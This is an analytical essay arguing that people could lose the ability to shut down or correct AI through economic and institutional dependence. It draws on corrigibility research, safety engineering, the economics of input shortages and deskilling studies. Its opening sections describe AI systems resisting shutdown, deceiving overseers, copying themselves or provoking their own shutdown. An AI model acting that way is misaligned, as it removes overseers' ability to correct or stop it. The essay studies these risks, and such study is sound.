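# Losing the ability to switch off or reform AI through dependence rather than resistance

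## The claim and the terms it needs

Loss of control over artificial intelligence means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or stop an AI system. Most explanations of how this could happen start with something the system does, such as hiding its aims, copying itself elsewhere or blocking an attempt to shut it down. Some writers describe another route, in which people keep every means of stopping the system but do not stop it because firms, hospitals, governments and other machines have come to rely on its work.

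*Correction* means switching off, replacing or reforming an AI system or a network of them. *Withdrawal* is narrower and means taking a system out of use, temporarily or permanently. *Deliberate resistance* is action by an AI system to prevent its own correction. *Entrenchment* happens when correction becomes more costly or difficult because of the system's place in society, rather than because of any effort by the system to protect itself.

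### The resistance premise

The classic argument that an AI will resist being switched off or changed starts from the AI's goals and assumes neither malice nor a survival instinct. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show tendencies including self-protection unless their designers explicitly counteract them. His example, in the transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very low by its own measure, and a capable enough planner will choose actions that keep it running. A robot with a different goal would also win fewer games, so a plan that protects the present goal scores better than one that lets programmers rewrite it. Staying on is useful for almost any goal, so the argument does not depend on which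 one the designers chose.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced that term for an AI system's property of not obstructing its own correction. More fully, a corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. They then tried to specify a goal that would produce this behaviour in a simple agent with a shutdown button. The obvious design gives the agent its ordinary goal while the button is unpressed and a fixed reward for shutting down once it is pressed. The agent then gains by preventing the press if the reward is too small, and by provoking it if the reward is too large, perhaps by doing harm so that the programmers reach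 for the button. Matching the reward to what the agent could earn with the button unpressed removes both incentives in the simplest version, but Soares and colleagues could not show that any proposal met all their requirements, and they called the problem wide open.

A critique on the website Human Progress rejects this premise, arguing that it attributes the habits of evolved organisms to machines whose goals are conditional and under outside control, and that properly designed systems need not develop any ambition to survive. Omohundro's claim covers only systems whose designers have taken no precautions, so the remaining disagreement is over whether anyone knows which precautions are the right ones. Even if the critique is correct, or engineers solve the problem, and every AI system stops when an authorised person presses the button, people could still lose the ability to correct their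 systems by becoming so dependent on them that nobody is willing to press it.

### What a correction needs

Policy documents cover this possibility unevenly. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control as the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). That definition would fit any cause, but the causes the Code names are all facts about the model, such as misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in its goals. The International AI Safety Report comes closer by distinguishing active loss of control, where a system's behaviour undermines human control, from passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Kulveit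 and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slow version of the passive kind, which grows with society's dependence on AI.

People may stop overseeing a system out of laziness or misplaced trust, and a scandal can bring their attention back. Entrenchment is harder to reverse, because attention alone does not restore control.

Stopping or correcting an AI system requires four things: a technical means of doing it, the authority to use that means, the willingness to use it, and consequences that people can tolerate. Suppose an AI system schedules staff for a group of hospitals, orders their drugs and decides which scans a radiologist sees first. The technical means exists if an engineer can cut the system's access to the hospitals' computers or restore an earlier version. The authority exists if the contract and the law let an identifiable person give the order. That authority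 is easy to lose, because the hospitals may control their own accounts while only the vendor can repair the model, and a regulator may have power over the vendor but not the hospitals.

The chief executive may have the means and the authority to act but still not do so, perhaps because she recommended the system to her board. If she does act, the outcome depends on whether the wards have a *fallback*, meaning people, older systems or rival products that could do the work after the system is withdrawn.

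Unwillingness to stop a system and a bad aftermath can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse because fear of a bad aftermath is an obvious reason for unwillingness. An executive may refuse to stop a system that her hospitals could easily do without. A minister may order a stop that the wards cannot cope with, so that the staff turn the system back on within a day. A change of management would end the executive's refusal but would not help the wards cope.

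### The correction condition

A rule of thumb helps to keep the mechanisms apart. It is a simplification made for that purpose and comes from no published model. A decision-maker corrects a system only when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the decision-maker gives to harm if the system continues, H is the size of the harm that would fall on the decision-maker, and C is the cost that the decision-maker expects to bear from correcting it.

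Suppose the hospital group sees a 2% chance of a failure that would cost it £500 million, which is an expected harm of £10 million. If stopping the system costs £4 million, the group stops it. Five years later, the human schedulers have left, the licence for the old software has lapsed, and stopping would cost £30 million. The group now carries on, even though the evidence of danger and the potential harm are the same. Dividing the inequality by H shows that the group acts only when p exceeds C/H. That threshold has risen from 0.8% to 6%, so the higher cost of stopping has the same effect as requiring stronger evidence of danger.

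Most of the mechanisms behind entrenchment raise C. *Dependence*, the loss that users and those who rely on them would suffer if a system were withdrawn, is the most visible part of it. When fallbacks decay, C rises further, because a disruption that once would have lasted a week now lasts until people have relearned the work. *Switching costs*, the one-time costs of moving to another system or to none, also add to C, and they tend to grow while p is still low. David Collingridge observed in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its harms. *Interdependence*, a relation in which systems need one another's outputs to keep working, adds the losses from everything else that stops when the system does.

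A *vested interest* is a stake in a system's continued operation held by someone who can influence whether it is stopped, and it can distort all three terms. For a vendor, C includes lost revenue, and H leaves out harm to strangers. If the hospital group's £500 million were only a tenth of the total harm, the public as a whole would want the system stopped once p passed 0.6%, even if the public paid the full £30 million, but the group would wait until p passed 6%. Someone whose career depends on the system may also estimate p to be lower than an outsider would. The loss of skills can also lower estimates of p without any self-interest, because people who no longer do a job are less able to notice when a machine does it badly.

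The formula assumes that correcting the system removes the harm, but this assumption can fail under competition. In the "production web" that Andrew Critch has described, automated companies trade with one another, and a company that pauses loses its place to rivals, so the harm continues. For a decision-maker in that position, H includes only the harm that stopping would prevent.

Deliberate resistance fits the same inequality. A system that fights back raises C, and a system that deceives its overseers lowers p. The dependence route faces a difficulty when H is the death of everyone, including the decision-maker, because p × H then exceeds any ordinary business cost even if p is very small. In that case, dependence can block a correction only if withdrawal would itself be ruinous, people badly misjudge p, they discount a harm that seems remote, or the harm arrives in steps that are each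 too small to justify the cost of stopping.

### Early versions of the idea

Samuel Butler stated the idea in a newspaper letter of 1863, which Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints. He urged the well-wishers of the human species to destroy every machine. He expanded the piece in 1865, as he recalls in a preface to *Erewhon*, and returned to its theme in that 1872 satirical novel. The narrator visits a country that has destroyed its machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so.

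In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise warns about the speed at which machines are changing rather than about any existing machine, and it urges people to check the change while they still can. The next chapter, *The Machines*, describes a case in which people lose every tool at once, along with all knowledge of how to make more, and concludes that the human race would be extinct in six weeks. The treatise therefore rules out removing all machines and calls for people to destroy as many as they can spare.

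Butler's remarks on steam are more exact. The population had grown because of steam, so suddenly withdrawing it would not return people to their earlier condition. It would be as though the population had doubled with no additional means of feeding it. Butler saw that withdrawing a machine does not undo the changes that followed its introduction, and that the harm depends on those changes.

Butler also illustrates the gap between means and willingness with an engine driver. The driver can stop his train whenever he chooses, but in Butler's account he can choose to do so only at points others have fixed, or when something blocks the line, because he depends on his masters for food and warmth. The treatise also includes an early description of people losing control without a fight. Its writer reports, and rejects with horror, the opinion that bondage to machines would arrive too gradually to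 shock anyone, and that most people would accept any arrangement that gave them better food and clothing more cheaply. On this view, no conflict between the desires of people and machines would ever lead to a confrontation.

*Erewhon* is still an imperfect precedent. The treatise gives machines a kind of cunning, since they serve in order to rule, and this blurs the line between dependence and intent. And its readers do destroy their machines, so in the story people accept the losses that correction brings and survive. Butler has a rival Erewhonian make the best objection, which is that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies. If he is right, giving up a machine is more like amputation than dismissing a servant, and relying on one is no more sinister than relying on a leg.

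Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine may act too fast for people to gather the information they need to intervene, so their criticism comes too late to matter. That is a failure of the technical means and has little to do with dependence. The political theorist Langdon Winner came closer to describing dependence in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that societies rearrange themselves to supply the conditions that large technical systems require, after which the failure of one link can disrupt the whole arrangement.

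Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the dependence argument to a wide public in 2000 with his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. The essay quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He condemned the crimes but thought the reasoning deserved an answer. Kaczynski argued that people would drift into accepting machine decisions because those decisions brought better results, without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. Eventually society would be too complex for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Much of the argument's force depends on that last claim, which assumes that no fallback would survive, and Kaczynski offered no evidence for that assumption.

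### Dependence among the obstacles to unplugging AI

Officials at Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked whether we can just unplug AI if it gets too dangerous. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut (2023) wrote up the answer he had given them. He set aside the motives a system might have for avoiding shutdown and asked what makes any system, artificial or natural, hard to stop. He listed six properties and thought that enough of any one of them could make a system hard to stop.

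Rapidity means that a system gains power too fast for people to react, as a flash flood does. Imperceptibility means that people don't notice the system gaining power, or notice but don't recognise the danger. Robustness means redundancy, such as when engineers design online services to survive the loss of some of their machines, which also makes the services harder to shut down on purpose. Defence covers weapons, propaganda and legal protection, whether in use or in reserve. Expansionism is replication and growth, as in computer viruses and invasive species, and it often brings the other properties with it. Dependence means that people recognise the harm and could switch the system off, but some or all of them still benefit from keeping it running.

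Sourbut explains dependence using institutions that are "too big to fail". Other things people value come to depend on a large bank, a supply chain or a telephone network, so removing it would damage them. One of his examples is oxygen. Early photosynthesis released it into the atmosphere and killed off almost all the life that existed at the time, but most life now depends on it. Dependence can form around something that was a disaster when it arrived, so strong dependence is weak evidence that the original change was good.

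The damage makes unplugging less attractive to whoever must decide. Sourbut thinks it may matter more that people whose livelihood or comfort would suffer have a reason to oppose the removal. The obstacle is then political, and he asks who the "we" is that intends to unplug the system. He points to energy production, where people find it hard to act together even though the climate risk is relatively clear, and expects agreement to be harder still on AI because its danger is more ambiguous.

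Sourbut expected the most immediate pressure against unplugging AI to come from this sort of collateral damage, and perhaps as much from emotional attachment to AI systems as from economic reliance on them. Developers who compete for market share have an incentive to encourage that reliance. He suggested avoiding dependence on increasingly capable and unproven systems, or preparing ways to relieve the damage when a dangerous system has to be shut down. All of this is argument by analogy, and he did not claim that it was very new. But his list does show that an AI system only has to be useful for people to become dependent on it, and need not be fast, hidden, hostile or able to copy itself.

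A commenter on the post goes further, expecting people to become so economically and emotionally dependent on narrow AI systems that switching them off would be unthinkable, even if everyone agreed, at least in words, that there was a 1% chance of someone or something turning those systems towards human extinction. A more general AI would later emerge and inherit the infrastructure. Under the correction condition, a 1% chance of extinction ought to outweigh almost any economic loss, so the forecast holds only if people do not believe the figure they recite or do not act on it. The scenario combines the two routes, with unplanned dependence coming first and resistance coming later, from a system that people by then rely on too heavily to remove.

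Writers best known for the resistance premise also grant part of this. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), notes that today's AIs run in corporate data centres and that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. Both men helped write *Corrigibility*.

Barrett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from safety engineering in December 2025. They used STAMP, a model of accidents that treats safety as a matter of control, and STPA, its companion method of hazard analysis. The analyst draws a loop in which a controller, here the people who run an AI service, sends commands to a process that contains the AI, and sensors report back on the process. The analyst then asks whether the controller might fail to give a necessary command, give an unnecessary one, give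 one at the wrong time or keep one up for the wrong length of time. The loop can fail because an AI system ignores its kill switch, or because a controller knows that the system should go offline and does not give the order.

Barrett and colleagues trace this second failure to dependence or to powerful interests. They give economic, operational, political and psychological reasons. An organisation may rely on the system for revenue or competitive advantage. Critical infrastructure may have come to depend on it, so taking it offline would cause serious disruption. Powerful investors may resist limits that would reduce their returns. Decision-makers who have committed money and reputation to a project may be biased against admitting a problem that calls for a shutdown.

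The economic and operational reasons raise C in the correction condition, and the political reason also raises it for any official whom the investors can punish. The psychological reason lowers p in the mind of the person whose job is to watch for danger. This last reason is the most useful addition to Sourbut's account because better information about the system would not necessarily remove it.

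Barrett and colleagues classify all of this as faults in the controller. The AI in their scenario may be working exactly as its designers intended, in which case inspecting the AI alone would not reveal the fault. They also describe how a sound control can weaken over time. After some years without an accident, people may take their luck as proof that a safety measure was unnecessary and relax it. They may also relax it to gain an advantage over competitors who keep stronger safeguards. An organisation can thus lose its readiness to withdraw a system without ever deciding to give it up.

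Barrett and colleagues developed their list by working through the parts of the loop and did not count real incidents. They tried the full framework on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chat messages for bomb threats. Their work therefore gives reasons why a controller might hold back but doesn't estimate how often controllers do. They also deliberately kept the model small, covering only human controllers in charge of a single process while it operates. It leaves out the regulators and managers above those controllers, except for their influence on the safety rules, and the effects of one AI-containing system on another.

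## Economic dependence and the cost of doing without AI

Sourbut, and Barrett and colleagues, explain why dependence makes correction costly, but neither estimates the cost. A single hospital group can estimate what doing without AI would cost it by adding up overtime, delayed operations and the price of a replacement. The estimate is harder for a whole economy, because a firm that loses an input changes how it works, its customers go elsewhere and its suppliers look for other buyers. Economists have faced the same problem with oil, gas and electricity, and their methods also apply to AI.

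### A first estimate from spending

The simplest way to estimate the output lost when an input becomes scarcer is to multiply the input's share of output by the fraction of the input that disappears. If an economy spends 5% of its output on AI services and loses a tenth of them, the estimated loss is about 0.5% of output.

The justification is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, state it for a change in the productivity of one producer. In slightly altered notation it reads

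d log Y / d log zᵢ = λᵢ

where Y is the economy's total output, zᵢ is the productivity of producer i, and λᵢ is that producer's sales divided by GDP. If AI companies' sales equal 5% of GDP and their productivity falls by 1%, total output falls by 0.05%. A fault that leaves the data centres and their staff in place but reduces what they deliver is a fall in productivity in this sense.

The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which firms buy AI services until the last unit is worth only what it costs. The price then measures what the economy loses when that unit goes. Firms will rearrange their work after the loss, but they had already arranged it as well as they could, so a small rearrangement gains them almost nothing. An analyst therefore needs only the sales figures to estimate the effect of a small loss, however easily firms can replace one input with another and whatever the network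 of suppliers looks like.

Withdrawing AI would remove its most valuable uses along with its least valuable ones. A bank might value an hour of AI spent tidying up presentations at a few pounds, and an hour spent detecting fraud at thousands of times as much. Baqaee and Farhi make the same point by comparing Walmart with electricity production. Losing electricity would do more damage, because few businesses could replace it, while shoppers could go to other stores. Yet Hulten's theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal damage, because each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP.

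The theorem is correct for small shocks. It is a first-order approximation, like predicting a car's position from its present speed, and it becomes inaccurate when a shock is large enough to change λ. Baqaee and Farhi added the next term in the approximation and applied it to the oil shocks of the 1970s, which raised their estimate of the damage from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%. Oil had become scarcer, but its price had risen so much that spending on it roughly quadrupled as a share of world output. The improved formula in effect uses the average of the shares before and after the shock, while the simple rule uses only the share before it.

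### When the input is hard to replace

A worked example shows how much the difficulty of replacement matters. Suppose that output is

Y = [0.95 + 0.05 × A^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where A is the quantity of AI services. Both Y and A equal 1 before the withdrawal. The quantity of everything else, such as labour, buildings and other machines, stays fixed at 1. The 0.05 is AI's initial share of output, an invented figure chosen for easy arithmetic.

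The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily other inputs can do AI's work. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of AI to other inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is zero, firms need the inputs in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without more AI. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = A^0.05, and AI's share of spending stays the same however scarce it is. At higher values, the inputs are closer to interchangeable.

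If a withdrawal removes 90% of AI services, A falls to 0.1. With σ at 0.5, r is −1 and A^r is 10. The bracket is then 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45, and output is 1/1.45, or 0.69, so the economy loses 31% of its output. The same steps give the other losses in the table.

| | AI cut by 10% | AI cut by 50% | AI cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule (share × cut) | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| σ = 2 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 6.7% |
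| σ = 1 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 10.9% |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.6% | 4.8% | 31% |

For a 10% cut, σ hardly matters and the simple rule is good enough. For a 90% cut, the loss at σ = 0.5 is about seven times the rule's estimate. Part of the gap comes from working in percentages. Economists usually apply the rule in logarithms, which gives a loss of 10.9% for the 90% cut. That figure is exactly right when σ is 1, and the true loss is smaller if substitution is easier and larger if it is harder.

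The 31% loss also implies that AI's share of output rises from 5% to 34%, because at σ = 0.5 users bid up the price of the remaining tenth of AI services. Anyone who predicts a loss of that size from these starting figures should be able to explain why firms would pay so much rather than find another way to do the work.

The formula becomes unreliable as A approaches zero. If σ is 1 or less, it implies zero output without AI, which cannot be true of an economy that managed without modern AI only a few years ago. If σ is 2, removing every AI service reduces output by 9.75%. A low σ can therefore reasonably describe a deep cut that leaves partial substitutes, such as older software, but not an economy with nothing that performs AI's functions.

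Suddenly losing AI could also cut output severely even if AI made up only a small share of spending in the national accounts. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI services become ten times as plentiful, raising A to 10. Their price would fall by a larger factor than their quantity rose, so their share of output would drop from 5% to about 0.5%. If A then fell to 0.1, output would fall by 34%, whereas a rule based on spending would predict a fall of about 0.5%.

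Baqaee and Farhi cite studies of other inputs that found values of σ well below 1, and sometimes close to zero, over the length of a business cycle. Those values describe whole categories of input, and substitution between competing firms in the same industry is usually much easier. Correcting a single company's AI model is therefore likely to cost far less than correcting every model of its kind, because customers can switch to a rival. They could not do so if all the leading models had the same fault.

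### Why the first days cost most

Substitution takes time. The morning after an AI system is withdrawn, a hospital has the staff on its rota and whatever instructions it has printed. Within a week it can cancel leave and postpone routine operations. Over several months it can hire schedulers, restore older software or sign a contract with another supplier. The elasticity of substitution, σ, therefore starts low and rises, a pattern economists call the Le Chatelier principle. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) gives the example of a glass-melting furnace, which probably can't switch from gas to fuel oil overnight but can if its owners have time to convert it.

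The effect on the total cost is large. Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 0.5 in the first month after a 90% withdrawal, 1 for the next five months and 2 for the rest of the year. The economy then loses 10.5% of the year's output, and a quarter of that loss occurs in the first month. If the withdrawal ends after two weeks, the economy loses 31% of two weeks' output, which is 1.2% of the year's.

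These figures can be put into the correction condition for a government that counts the whole national loss as its own and fears a harm, H, equal to ten years of output. Such a government would accept the year-long withdrawal only if it put the probability of that harm above about 1%. If engineers could repair the system in two weeks, it would accept the two-week withdrawal at a probability above about 0.1%. The repair time may therefore affect the decision as much as the economy's reliance on AI does.

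Substitution is also easier for an economy than for the firms in it. Moll and colleagues cite Hendrik Houthakker's 1955 result that an economy can have a σ of 1 even though every firm in it has a σ of zero. No firm changes its methods, but business moves from firms that need a lot of the scarce input to firms that need little. For example, a translation agency that cannot work without AI might close while its clients go to agencies that still employ translators. A company may therefore be unable to function without AI even though the country could. This adjustment depends on some firms using less AI than others, so it weakens as firms in an industry adopt the same methods.

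### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is an unusually clear test of this reasoning, because economists published a forecast before it happened and others published much gloomier ones. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany imported about 55% of its gas from Russia. Its imports came by pipeline, and it had no terminal of its own for receiving liquefied gas by ship. Gas accounted for only about 1% of national spending.

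On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists published *What If?*, which estimated the cost of immediately stopping Russian energy imports. They used a model by Baqaee and Farhi that covers 40 countries and 30 industries and traces how a shortage in one industry affects others. They forecast that output over the following year would be 1% to 3% lower than if the imports continued. The model's highest estimate was 2.3%, but they rounded it up to 3% because the model left out some of the ways in which falling consumer spending can deepen a recession.

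Industry and politicians expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, the chief executive of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to use mathematical models that did not really work. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at between 6% and 12.7% of output, while the central bank, which had no such funding, estimated 5.1%. The head of an industry-financed institute warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed. The government decided to keep buying the gas.

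Russia then reduced the flow of gas through the main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and halted it at the end of August. Moll and colleagues found that between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Extra gas from other countries, above all Norway, equalled 33% of usual consumption. Germans also used 20% less gas, with industry cutting its use by 26% and households by 17%. Together, the extra supply and lower use slightly exceeded the loss, and most of the surplus went into storage.

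Germany's economy grew by nearly 2% in 2022, shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of that year and then stagnated. These figures make the most pessimistic forecasts implausible, although they do not measure the cost of the cut-off directly, since nobody can observe how Germany would have done with the gas. For the cut-off to have reduced output by 12%, the economy would have had to be on course to grow by around 12% without it. Moll and Schularick were judging a forecast they had helped write, but James Hamilton, an economist who commented on their paper and has long studied oil shocks, agreed that the forecast had proved largely correct.

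The most revealing evidence comes from industry. If σ had been zero throughout the supply chain, a 26% cut in industrial gas would have reduced industrial production by 26%. Production in energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals and paper, did fall by nearly 20%, but production in the rest of industry declined only slightly. BASF made much less ammonia in Germany, where gas was expensive, and imported it from its plants abroad, which served its customers just as well. In other cases, firms switched fuels. Moll and colleagues collected 36 examples of firms and households finding ways around the shortage.

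Moll and colleagues use a formula of the same type as the one in the AI example, with a share of 1%, to explain why the total loss was small. If gas supplies fall by 20%, output falls by 20% when σ is zero, by 2.7% when σ is 0.05 and by 0.2% when σ is 1. An engineer looking at one factory might well treat a σ of 0.05 as zero, yet it is enough to avoid most of the loss. Prices were consistent with this. Gas rose from about 1% of national spending to about 4%, as one of the calculations in *What If?* had assumed. For that rise and a 30% fall in gas imports, the improved version of Hulten's rule gives a loss of about 1%.

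But this reassuring result depends on the size of the cut. With the same 1% share and σ of 0.05, the formula gives a loss of 36% when half the gas disappears and 87% when nine-tenths does. Substitution at the margins can absorb a moderate shortage, but opportunities to substitute run out as the shortage grows. Germany's shortage stayed moderate because other suppliers replaced most of the gas Russia withheld.

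Hamilton considered that help from outside the most important reason for the mild outcome. Germany had re-exported a lot of gas before the war, so much of the fall in its imports was matched by a fall in its exports. He also pointed out that the simple formula assumes all labour and capital stay in use, which rules out a recession. After past oil shocks, people bought fewer cars, and much of the economic damage came from the factories and workers left idle. The AI example makes the same assumption, so the losses in the table would be too low if firms that lost their AI also dismissed staff or cancelled investment.

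Moll and colleagues then asked whether Germany could have stopped buying Russian gas at the start of April 2022, as supporters of an embargo had wanted. German gas storage was about 65% full when the following winter ended. Without the Russian gas that arrived from April onwards, it would still have been about 25% full, even if nobody had saved any more gas in response. They concluded that Germany's leaders had probably overestimated the country's dependence on Russia.

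An overestimate of this kind raises C in the correction condition. Germany had the technical means and the authority to stop importing the gas, but it held back partly because it expected a cost that turned out to be exaggerated. Uncertainty had a similar effect. Jörg Kukies, who ran the economics division in Scholz's office, said that nobody would ever be able to determine whether the loss would be 2% or 10%, and described the government's policy as a pragmatic middle course.

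Tarek Hassan, the other economist who commented on the paper, compared what executives told the public with what they told investors. Within a month of warning about the destruction of the economy, Brudermüller told investors that BASF was preparing to replace natural gas at its European sites where technically feasible. BASF's managers also acknowledged that they could cut gas use by up to half without stopping production. Estimates of the cost of withdrawing AI would benefit from similar statements to investors, who would lose money if the speaker got it wrong.

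### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Germany could burn Norwegian gas in the same boilers as Russian gas. AI models are less interchangeable, but if a company or regulator withdraws one model while rivals remain on sale, its users are in a similar position. They can carry on after a costly switch. The comparison fails if the reason for withdrawal applies to every advanced model, as it might if researchers found that a common training method produced dangerous behaviour. The cut would then be closer to 90% than to 20%, and no country would have an unaffected supply to sell.

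The timing of an AI shutdown would also be less favourable. Germany had gas in storage, and the debate over an embargo began as the heating season was ending, so the country had several months to prepare for winter, when demand for gas is about three times as high as in summer. A hospital cannot stockpile AI readings of scans it has not yet taken. The closest equivalent to a reserve is an older model kept ready to run, but it may share the fault that prompted the withdrawal. And a danger serious enough to justify switching off AI across an economy might not leave months to prepare.

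Rising prices drove much of Germany's cut in gas use, and the people who valued gas least gave it up first. The German government protected households with payments based on their past consumption, so they still saved the full market price of any gas they didn't use. Hassan stressed that forecasts based on this kind of formula hold only if prices can direct supply to those who value it most. An order to switch off AI might hit a hospital's triage system and a company's advertising generator equally. The 31% loss in the worked example assumes that the remaining tenth of AI services goes to the most valuable uses, so a withdrawal that didn't protect those uses would cause a larger loss.

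In some ways, AI would be easier to do without than Russian deliveries were. People did AI's work until recently and many still know how, although that advantage shrinks as they leave or fall out of practice. A government withdrawing AI can also choose the date and warn users, whereas Russia chose when to reduce its deliveries. If the danger allows even a few weeks' delay, firms can use that time to raise σ before the withdrawal.

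Gas may not be the right precedent. In the discussion of the paper, Benjamin Harris asked why the recent shortage of computer chips had done more economic damage than the loss of Russian gas. Rebecca Freeman suggested that the gas supply chain might be unusually adaptable. Chips are probably harder to replace partly because manufacturers design their products around particular chips, and a different chip may not fit. AI used as a general assistant is replaceable in the way gas is, because another model can draft the same letter. As with chips, replacement is harder when a firm has built AI into its ordering, accounts and customer records and spent years adjusting to how one model behaves.

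### Use of AI and dependence on it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. On its current question, 22% of firms said they did, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. The growth is fast, but these figures don't measure what firms would lose without AI.

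A survey that counts AI users doesn't measure how much they depend on AI. A florist who asks a chatbot for slogans and an insurer whose claims system would stop without AI both count as users, though the florist would barely notice losing it. The survey can also miss businesses that depend on AI indirectly. A shop that has never used AI would answer no, even if its deliveries would stop without the AI that runs its wholesaler's warehouse.

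As a rough estimate, if the 22% of firms that use AI produce 22% of output and would each lose a tenth of it without AI, the economy would lose 2.2% of its output, which is within the range that *What If?* forecast for Germany. The loss would be smaller if customers could move to the other 78% of firms, and larger if AI users were bigger than the average firm or supplied many of the others. The one-tenth is a guess, and it matters more to the result than the Census figure of 22% does.

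To get better estimates, a survey could ask firms how much of their work would stop within a day of losing AI, how much would still be stopped after a month, and what they would use instead. The answers for the two periods would give a rough idea of σ and how quickly it rises. Hassan's study of gas suggests a second source. He counted how often executives mentioned gas supplies when speaking to investors. Even at the height of the crisis, gas accounted for only about 2% of the risks that German firms discussed, compared with 7.7% for inflation, and the mentions were concentrated among utilities and producers of basic materials. A similar count for AI failures could show which industries see losing AI as a threat, and it would be available within weeks.

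Repeating such measurements would matter more than getting any one of them exactly right. The share of firms using AI could stay at 22% for years while dependence grew inside those firms, as they gave AI more important work and laid off the people who used to do it.

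## Loss of the skills and systems that could take over

When an organisation automates a job, it often keeps a few people to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that these people gradually lose the skills they would need in an emergency. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators' knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. An operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation,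 and starts without a clear picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the process.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. She drew on earlier studies of operators and did not measure how fast the skills decline. She also doubted whether the remaining staff would notice a fault, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

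### How a fallback disappears

The hospital group's scheduling system shows how this might happen. The human schedulers start checking the AI's rotas instead of drawing up their own, so they get less practice. When one of them leaves, the group sees no reason to hire a replacement, and with no new recruits it stops training people. It keeps the old scheduling software only until the licence comes up for renewal or it buys a payroll system that can't connect to the software. Each step saves money, and the group can lose its fallback without anyone deciding to give it up.

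The hospitals also come to rely on the AI's speed. Suppose ten radiologists can read 500 scans a day between them without AI and 1,000 with it, and the hospitals book patients accordingly. If the group withdraws the AI, the radiologists fall behind by 500 scans a day even if they have kept all their skill. After 20 working days, the backlog is 10,000 scans, which would take them another 20 days to clear if no new patients arrived. A fallback therefore needs enough skilled radiologists, and testing each one's skill won't reveal a shortage.

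Recruitment shows some signs of weakening already. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites economic models in which automating junior tasks removes the work through which beginners learn skills that are hard to teach in a classroom. If those models are right, a fall in junior hiring now will lead to a shortage of experienced staff years later, which will be slow to correct.

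But a profession might train fewer people for reasons other than AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-led programming, describes a coding school, Epicodus, whose enrolment fell by more than 75% in the year to January 2024. The school did not publicly attribute the fall to AI.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most discussed evidence that experienced workers lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

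*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Once AI was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether it was used. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

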